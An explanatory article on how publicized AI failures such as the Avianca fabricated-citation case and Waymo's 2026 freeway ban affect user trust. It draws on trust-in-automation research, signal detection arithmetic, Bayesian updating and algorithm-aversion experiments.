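# Do widely publicized AI failures make users better calibrated or more cynical?

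## What is the difference between a calibrated user and a cynical one?

A publicized failure is an error by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people learn of from the press, social media or an official report rather than from their own use. Such news can teach people which outputs to check, but it can also make them distrust AI in general. Researchers studied both responses long before today's AI chatbots appeared, in work on trust in automation among people such as pilots, ships' crews and factory operators.

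In a well-known case from June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in a passenger's injury suit against the airline Avianca. The brief cited six court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT and had not looked them up. Two office workers who use ChatGPT most days might react to this story differently. One keeps using it for letters and summaries but now looks up every reference it produces. Her colleague decides that AI makes things up and stops trusting it for anything, including spreadsheet formulas and translations. The first worker is better calibrated because she has learned where the errors are, but both could truthfully tell a pollster that they trust AI less than they used to.

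### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, by failing to monitor it or letting its output bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering how that affects the people left doing the rest. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how often the condition to be detected occurs. When fires are rare, even a decent smoke detector will give mostly false alarms.

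Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both done damage. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes operators at some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

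Chatbot users can accept or reject each answer separately, which allows more precise definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. Avoiding both requires selective reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

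Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, and it can also depend on workload, lack of time, a person's confidence in doing the job by hand, or the effort of switching the system on. An employee may think poorly of her firm's AI tool and still use it all day because the deadline leaves her no choice.

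The evidence is mixed on whether low trust is a sign of good judgement. Lee and See report that people with a trusting disposition are no more gullible than others. They also cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Shaw and Nave found the reverse in experiments with a chatbot reported in January 2026, where participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Lee and See's evidence concerns a general disposition, while Shaw and Nave's concerns people's opinion of AI. Neither supports using a trust questionnaire to judge how discerning a person is.

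### Three ways for trust to fit the facts

Lee and See assess whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, so it is poor when a person trusts a very good system and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one function of a system and doubts another. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as conditions change from moment to moment.

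A user can be calibrated on average without knowing which answers are wrong. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a user who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average, but she can still be fooled by an invented court case. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which particular answers are errors. In one of its illustrations, a model must withhold more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, because its confidence signal separates right from wrong too poorly. To be usefully calibrated, a user therefore needs trust that matches reliability by kind of task as well as overall. An office worker who looks up a chatbot's references has gained this functional specificity, unlike a colleague who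 has changed only his general level of trust.

### A thousand answers

Signal detection theory can be used to measure the difference between a calibrated user and a cynical one. Suppose right answers seem somewhat more plausible to a user on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. She accepts any answer that seems plausible enough to pass her threshold. What she accepts then depends on how different right and wrong answers look to her and on where she sets the threshold.

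Neither is directly visible, but two counts are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of right answers she accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z turns a share into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means she leans towards accepting answers, and c rises as she becomes more reluctant to accept them. The formulas assume that plausibility varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two measures to people who take advice from AI.

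Now give a user 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. The figures are invented, but simple enough to follow all the way through.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | All answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 855 (95%) | 80 (80%) | 935 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Cynical | 720 (80%) | 52 (52%) | 772 | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| Selective | 837 (93%) | 40 (40%) | 877 | 1.73 | −0.61 |
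| Mildly cynical | 810 (90%) | 68 (68%) | 878 | 0.81 | −0.87 |

The cynical user catches 28 more errors than before, but he also rejects 135 more right answers. His sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has not changed (the gap between 0.80 and 0.79 comes from rounding the percentages). He has only become less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Since only one answer in ten is wrong, most of the answers he rejects are right: 180 out of 228.

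The selective user catches 40 more errors and gives up 18 right answers. She could do this just by looking up every reference. Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers are invented references. She catches all 50 of those and still accepts 80% of the other 50, which leaves 40 accepted errors. The 18 lost right answers would be genuine references that she failed to find.

The cynical user gives up about five right answers for each extra error he catches. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a lawyer about to sign a court filing, accepting one fabrication may well do more harm than rejecting five right answers, in which case a stricter standard is prudent. So a rise in c with a flat d′ shows that someone has become warier without becoming more discerning. It does not yet show cynicism, which is distrust that stays the same whatever the evidence about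 a particular system or task. To establish cynicism, a researcher would have to check whether c falls again for a system with a good record.

Shaw and Nave's evidence suggests that the starting user is fairly realistic. They gave people short reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, along with an embedded chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, confidently explained, on others. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 by the formulas above.

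A later experiment in the same series shows that people can become more selective about which answers they rely on. One group earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right; a control group got neither. The control group followed 87.6% of the right answers and 80.0% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.31. The group with pay and feedback followed 92.2% and 57.7%, for a d′ of about 1.22. A different threshold for accepting answers could not alone explain why this group accepted more right answers but fewer wrong ones. Still, these participants got immediate feedback on every puzzle, which is very different from reading about someone else's lawsuit.

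### Why lower trust or lower use settles nothing

The mildly cynical user in the last row of the table accepts 878 answers, and the selective user accepts 877. A company looking at its usage logs would see that both had cut back by about the same amount, but the selective user now catches 40 more errors than before and the mildly cynical user only 12 more. Trust ratings are no better at distinguishing them, since both users could give the same lower score. Telling them apart requires measuring F alongside H, which is possible only if someone knows which answers were wrong.

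Confidence can also rise without any change in discernment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored discernment as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. When the researchers lengthened the explanations, confidence rose but discernment did not. Presumably, a headline about an AI failure can likewise lower confidence without improving discernment.

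Those participants had little specialist knowledge, and in the trivia part of the study they were told not to look anything up. The selective user above has a d′ of 1.73, which comes to about 0.89 on the same scale, higher than most language models score when separating their own right answers from their wrong ones. She reaches that score by checking a legal database, and could not reach it by reading more suspiciously.

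Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and they excluded from their review several experiments that measured only agreement with the AI, accuracy, or how often people switched their answers. Similarly, in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, Irlenbusch (2026) says that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone, without comparing the behaviour with evidence of how good the system is. By this standard, much of the evidence cited in public argument about AI failures, especially opinion polls, cannot show whether users are calibrated.

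Even studies that report H and F need careful reading, because they do not all count the same answers. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and looked only at cases where the person had at first disagreed with the AI. People then adopted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, compared with 92.7% and 79.8% in the puzzle experiment. Much of this gap may come from the counting rather than from greater scepticism, because leaving out cases where the person already agreed with the AI lowers both shares.

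People who give up on AI altogether are harder to measure. If a user accepts nothing, H and F are both zero and d′ is undefined. If he never opens the chatbot, he drops out of the data. Participants in the first puzzle experiment left the chat unopened on nearly half the trials, and the follow rates exclude those trials. In a study of AI use after a scandal, users could therefore appear more discerning simply because the most disillusioned have left.

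### Outcomes that fit neither picture

A reader of the Avianca story may carry on as before. That is the right response if she never asked ChatGPT for references. But she may be someone who does ask for them and still doesn't look them up.

She may also ask as many questions as before and accept nearly as many answers, but spend more time checking them. Usage logs don't show this extra checking. H and F measure its result, but not how much effort it took or which answers were checked. Someone who verified every answer would have a very high d′ even if they had learned nothing about which kinds of answer tend to fail. To find out whether users have learned which answers to check, a study must record what they check, by kind of task.

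A user may also come to distrust AI without changing how he uses it. He tells friends that AI is a racket and pastes its answers into his reports that same afternoon. Lee and See's chain from attitude to behaviour allows for this, as it does for the employee with a deadline, and Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. This is arguably the worst combination, because he has become distrustful but still accepts 80 of every 100 wrong answers. He would be counted as cynical in a survey, although a log of his acceptances would show no effect of the news.

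### Distrust of the maker, and news from elsewhere

It also matters what a user distrusts. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). News of invented court cases is about performance. A report that a company had known of a fault and kept quiet would be about purpose, and would affect trust in the company more than trust in any one output. Trust in one can change without trust in the other. Lee and See cite workplace research in which employees' trust in a supervisor and their trust in the organisation depended on different things.

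In signal detection terms, distrust of a chatbot's maker will usually raise a user's threshold for accepting answers without improving sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A low opinion of OpenAI's executives doesn't help anyone spot which of six citations is false. Suspicion of the company does improve judgement when someone asks a chatbot to compare its maker's products with a competitor's, because there is good reason to doubt that answer. People may also refuse AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as privacy, without having misjudged its error rate. Irlenbusch counts concerns about agency and dignity among these reasons and warns against treating all such resistance as irrational.

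Finally, a publicized failure happened to somebody else, whereas most laboratory work on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, has people watch the errors themselves. In Lee and See's model, reputation and gossip help set trust before a person has any experience of her own. Their influence depends partly on whether she can connect the other person's situation with hers. A paralegal can immediately connect the Avianca case with her own work, but a translator may take from it only that "AI makes things up".

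Some evidence suggests that the cases people see affect their calibration more than what they are told beforehand. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) had 418 people in Britain each judge 15 predictions from a skin cancer classifier. The study varied how much participants were told about the system's limits and which set of cases they saw. The set of cases explained substantially more of the differences in how well trust matched performance. But participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, and they never learned which predictions were wrong because the study withheld the true diagnoses. A newspaper story about a failure does report that a specific output was wrong, but it covers a single case and leaves out the thousands that went right.

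## How much should one reported failure change a reasonable user's mind?

To judge whether people overreact to a news story, we first have to work out how much they ought to react. Simple arithmetic helps, and the answer depends on whether the user ran into the failure herself or a journalist picked it out.

### A failure drawn at random

Suppose a user's experience with a chatbot is equivalent to about 20 checked answers, 18 right and 2 wrong. Statisticians often describe a belief about a success rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of successes and failures. This user's belief would be Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 18/20, or 90%.

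She now checks one more answer, chosen at random, and finds it wrong. To apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, she adds one to the count of failures. Her belief becomes Beta(18, 3), with a mean of 18/21, or about 86%.

How far one reported failure should lower a user's estimate of an AI's accuracy depends on how much experience she has with it. If she starts at 90% after 200 answers, Beta(180, 20), one failure lowers her estimate only to 89.6%, but if she starts there after just ten, Beta(9, 1), it falls to 82%. A newcomer can therefore reasonably react more strongly than a veteran. If a user with 20 answers, Beta(18, 2), drops from 90% to 70%, she has reacted as if she had seen almost six failures in a row.

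### A failure picked out of a billion

Reporters choose which failures make the news, and they look for the worst ones. Suppose people use the chatbot a billion times. Reporters have 10 million failures to choose from if it fails 1% of the time, and still have 100,000 if it fails 0.01% of the time. A story is nearly certain to appear in both cases, so it barely helps a reader tell which failure rate is right. Her estimate of the overall success rate should stay very close to 90%, and not drop even to 86%.

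This argument assumes that enough of the failures are newsworthy. The table shows what happens when few of them are.

| Failure rate | Failures in a billion uses | Chance of a story if 1 failure in 10,000 is newsworthy | Chance of a story if 1 in a million is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 10% |

In the last column, a story is about ten times as likely with the worse system, so a reader does learn something about the overall rate. An ordinary blunder, such as an invented reference, probably belongs in the previous column. The kind of disaster that a good system might never produce is stronger evidence.

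The number of news stories about AI failures is a poor guide to how often AI fails, because it also grows with use and press interest. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, similarly says that as its cars drive more miles, the number of crashes can rise even while the rate per mile falls. If the miles double and the crash rate drops by a quarter, the number of crashes still rises by 50%.

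News coverage also favors failures that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show that a court case cited by an AI does not exist. But a summary that omits a crucial contract clause will rarely make headlines, however often it happens. Someone who relied only on the news to decide what to check would guard against the wrong mix of errors.

### What a reader can still learn

A news story can show that a certain kind of failure can happen, what triggers it, how much harm it can do, and whether the maker's assurances were false. A reader can learn all of this without knowing how often the system fails.

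Suppose an office worker does not know how her chatbot produces references. She thinks it equally likely that it looks them up in a database, in which case 99% are right and none are made up, or that it composes them like any other sentence, in which case 70% are right. (These figures are hypothetical.) She therefore expects 84.5% of them to be right. Then she reads about the Avianca brief, which cited six made-up court decisions. That rules out the database, so her expectation drops to 70%. If she asks for references in one of every twenty questions, her expectation for the chatbot as a whole falls by only about 0.7 of a percentage point. A reasonable user would therefore change her mind slightly about the chatbot overall and much more about the affected kind of task.

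The details of a story can even be evidence of how often a failure happens. If each citation in a brief had an independent 1% chance of being invented, the chance of six inventions together would be one in a trillion, too low to expect even one such brief among a billion. So either the chatbot invents cases far more often when asked for that kind of precedent, or one invention makes the next more likely. Either way, a lawyer who finds one invented citation should suspect the others.

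A report of a severe failure can give users good reason to check answers more often, even if they think no worse of the chatbot. Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check takes $5 worth of time, it is worthwhile for a lawyer who risks a $5,000 fine whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. For someone whose mistake would mean $20 of rework, it is worthwhile only above 25%. News of the fine can therefore rightly change the habits of a lawyer who already knew the exact error rate but thought a bad citation would lead only to an apology.

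### Waymo's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that three cars had driven into a section of U.S. Route 101 that was closed for construction, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

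Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had roughly 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

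Waymo's record over 271 million miles is good evidence about a ride across town, but it provides very little evidence about how the car will handle roadworks on a freeway. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. The lack of injuries doesn't make the freeway incidents trivial, because people work in those closures and even a rare mistake there could kill someone.

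The incidents also affect how far a user should trust Waymo's assurances. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the company had already recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis in June after they entered highway construction zones at least 13 times. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. A department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the November incidents came after corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May. Something comparable may have happened on ordinary streets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy. Investigators have yet to determine whether that remedy failed. Still, a reader has good reason to doubt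 Waymo's next announcement of a fix, but much less reason to expect a crash on an ordinary trip.

### Shared faults and replaced models

We learn almost nothing about other drivers when one human driver strays into a work zone, but when a robotaxi does, others in its fleet may make the same mistake because they all use the same driving system. Waymo's two recalls in November covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A fault in a language model can likewise turn up in every product built on it, so a user who reads about one failure can sensibly distrust all those products for the same task.

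Models from different companies may also share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a second model will fail where the first one did.

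*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, comes closer to that. It found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. But part of that correlation comes from scoring every model against the same outcome, so that an upset nobody could have foreseen counts as an error in the same direction for all three. The models' training data may also have included some of the answers.

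So some generalization is justified, but neither study shows how much. The office worker can still make a rough estimate. Suppose the Avianca story raises her estimate of the chance that a rival chatbot also composes its references from 50% to 75%. She should then expect about 77% of the rival's references to be right. That lowers her expectation half as much as she lowered it for the chatbot in the news.

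Reports also go out of date because AI companies replace their models within months. The Avianca story from 2023 concerns software that few people still use. Good records go out of date for the same reason. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. Waymo pools data across software releases because there would be too little on each one alone. A new version may still have the old fault, as the freeway closures showed, so a reasonable user would test the affected task again after an update. An office worker can do that with ten references in a few minutes, but a passenger can't do it on a freeway and has to depend on the regulator.

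### Outages blamed on AI

News coverage sometimes associates AI with a failure it may not have caused. In the week from November 11, 2026, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), reported that the government and the companies knew of no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patching security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws, so it played an indirect part in that outage.

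Many people blamed AI all the same. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's term. Tangermann (2026) explained in the body of *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that organisations had overloaded their systems by rushing out updates against AI-equipped hackers, but anyone who read only the headline would have got a different explanation.

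Someone who used a chatbot to summarise documents had no reason to trust its summaries less after that week, because no one had reported a wrong answer from a chatbot. She might reasonably worry more about rushed security patches. She should also stay open to later findings, since a lack of evidence in the first fortnight doesn't prove that AI-written code played no part. If investigators did trace an outage to such code, that should mainly change her view of AI-written code.

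Outages may not even have become more common. Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Downdetector, a site where people log service problems, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to November 16, the most for any week in a year. Yet the previous 30 days had brought only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Complaints measure how many people an outage affects and annoys, and that week drew attention because it was a bad one.

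### Why people may depart from the benchmark

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. An invented court case is easier to remember than a thousand correct answers. As the engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker, "No one notices when things go right." A reader who relies on this shortcut will treat one failure picked from a billion answers as typical and lower her estimate of the AI's reliability too far. Availability can also make people complacent. A user who has never caught her chatbot in an error can easily recall dozens of answers that seemed fine, including wrong ones she didn't notice.

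Other people add to the effect. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain why risks that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and economic damage. In its framework, a risk is amplified first as people and institutions pass on information about it, and then again in society's response. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) adds that people can also play a risk down, and that the effects of an event can spread far beyond those it harmed directly. The outages fit both stages. Headlines blamed AI rather than rushed patching, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) linked the disruptions to panic buying.

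Some evidence supports the framework. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which a message about a controversial topic became more alarming as it passed along a chain of people. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification did much to shape their social and economic impact. It also found that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk, so the public was not reacting at random.

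However, a framework that allows for both exaggeration and neglect can explain almost any reaction after the fact. A strong reaction to Waymo's ban might be amplification, or it might be a fair response to a fix that failed. Knowing what people now doubt would help distinguish the two. The evidence would justify doubts about freeway rides and Waymo's next announcement, but not a loss of faith in chatbots.

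## What happens when people watch an AI make mistakes?

In the best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's errors, participants saw the errors themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the reaction its name, reports five studies of 206 to 1,036 participants. In each study, people bet money on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was a formula built from past data, far simpler than a chatbot, but it forecast better than the people did.

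### Betting against the better forecaster

In Study 1, participants played business school admissions officers and used application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how real students had later ranked among their classmates. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with each student's true rank. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves and then saw the true ranks. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true rank.

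Studies 3a and 3b used US states instead of students, and participants ranked the states by number of departing airline passengers. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* reanalyze the original data and report how many people chose the model in Study 1 and in Study 3b, the largest of the five studies.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
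|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing a model's errors cut the share of people who bet on it from about 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. The drops in Studies 3a and 4 were also significant. People's choices barely changed after they saw their own errors. Pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because the human forecaster in Study 4 was a stranger. Study 2 had no comparison group because everyone saw both forecasters, but people were reluctant to use the model under all three pay rules.

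The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model forecast more accurately. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in Study 3a that difference could have been due to chance.

Watching the errors improved people's estimates of the model's accuracy. In Study 1, the control group thought that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth, while the group that had watched only the model said 28%. The true figure was about 18%, based on the average of $1.78 the model would have earned over ten forecasts. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, though their own true figure was about 14%. They still rated the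 model slightly higher on average, but 77% of them bet on themselves.

After seeing the model's forecasts, people judged its accuracy more realistically but were less likely to make the right choice between it and a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. People seem to want a machine to be clearly better before they give up their own judgement, and an inflated opinion of the model had been leading many of them to the right choice. Lower confidence explained only part of the drop in how many people chose the model. Among people who rated the model below the human, those who had seen its forecasts were especially unlikely to choose it.

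### A choice with no middle option

None of the five studies could show whether people became more selective about when to use the model. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, one choice covered all ten forecasts, so participants couldn't use the model for ordinary applicants and their own judgement for unusual ones. Studies 3a and 3b asked each person for one choice about one state. The studies could measure a change in people's willingness to accept the model's forecasts, but not in their ability to tell its good forecasts from its bad ones.

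Some participants might well have used a middle option, such as dividing the work between the human and the model. In Studies 2 and 4, people rated the human forecaster better than the model at detecting exceptions, but worse at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, which is a reasonable basis for such a division. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) cites a 2018 follow-up in which the same three researchers let people alter an algorithm's output. Aversion fell significantly, even when people could make only minor changes, so part of their aversion may have been to handing over the whole decision.

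### Before the first error

People who have not seen an algorithm err often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds and then guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

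weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who starts at 183 pounds and moves to 173 after seeing an estimate of 163 has gone halfway toward the advice, for a score of 0.5. Participants averaged 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced the estimate and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When another group could pick its adviser, 39 of 52 people chose the algorithm over a fellow participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic attraction results, and the researchers, on average, wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

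The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between it and their own estimate. National security professionals also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

These results fit with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose control groups also mostly chose the model, as Logg and colleagues point out. People can start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it once they see its errors, but they don't always. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people kept agreeing more with an "expert system" than with a human, even after seeing the system err.

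*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* argues that people may judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's because human judgement is the conventional option. If so, the extra harshness should fade as AI becomes the usual way to do a job, and experiments from 2015 may overstate how large it is today.

### Mistakes that anyone can see

People may also be reacting to the kind of mistake rather than to the machine. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, defined as those that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In a numerical estimation task and a reasoning task with a large language model, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. People avoided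 another person who made a blatant mistake in much the same way. A further experiment repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion and found that blatant mistakes contributed to the effect there too.

This weakens the claim that people hold machines to a special standard. In the 2015 studies, the model and the humans made different mistakes, so people may have been comparing how obvious the errors were as well as who or what made them. There was already a hint of this in Study 4, where seeing a stranger's errors did significantly lower confidence in the stranger. However, Müller-Trede and colleagues' abstract gives no effect sizes, so it remains unclear how much of the original effect blatant mistakes explain. The abstract also doesn't compare how often people went on to accept right and wrong answers.

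Avoiding an adviser after a blatant mistake can be sensible for someone who has no other way to judge. Suppose a novice receives 20 answers but can check only the four easiest, and one of those is wrong. She sees a failure rate of 25%, while an expert who can check all 20 finds two errors, or 10%. The novice is judging fairly from less evidence, which happens to look worse. This could explain another of the 2026 findings, that boosting people's expertise weakened their reaction to blatant mistakes. The novice could just as easily underestimate the failure rate, since subtle mistakes look like right answers to her. Whether an AI's failure on an easy task is good evidence of how it will do on harder ones is a separate question.

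### How trust moves from one answer to the next

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured people's trust in an automated aid after each of its recommendations. The 75 participants studied a set of pictures and then tried to recognise them in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose between two pictures, saw which one the aid recommended, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

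A correct recommendation from the aid raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Trust fell most when a participant had chosen correctly and then switched to the aid's wrong answer. It rose most when the aid's recommendation led a participant to correct a mistake.

A perfectly rational user would show this imbalance too, although researchers call it a negativity bias. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a user who thinks a system is right 90% of the time should change her estimate nine times as much after a failure as after a success, because the failure is much more surprising. If she thinks it is right 70% of the time, she should change her estimate only about 2.3 times as much after a failure.

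Yang and colleagues' participants reacted roughly three times as strongly to failures as to successes, with no significant difference between the three aids. Trust ratings can be compared only loosely with probabilities, but the comparison gives little reason to think that failures weighed too heavily. Trust still rose with reliability, averaging 57, 74 and 82 after the last trial for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time.

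The severity of a mistake also matters. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people review 14 images with an AI classifier, acting as either a military operator or a social media moderator. Most groups saw the classifier raise one false alarm, at the start, at the end or at a random point. When the error came on the last image, trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The differences were significant only in the military role.

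Studies disagree about whether an early or a late error does more damage. Freel and colleagues found that people often forgave an early mistake once the classifier got the remaining images right. But participants rated their trust straight after the last image, so a late error had no later successes to offset it. Freel and colleagues also cite a robot study in which severe errors at the start of an interaction did more harm than errors at the end. In another experiment they cite, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

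### Trust that does not recover

A long run of poor performance may do more lasting harm to trust than a single error. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people's trust in an automated aid fell even though its accuracy improved from 50% to 100% over 300 trials.

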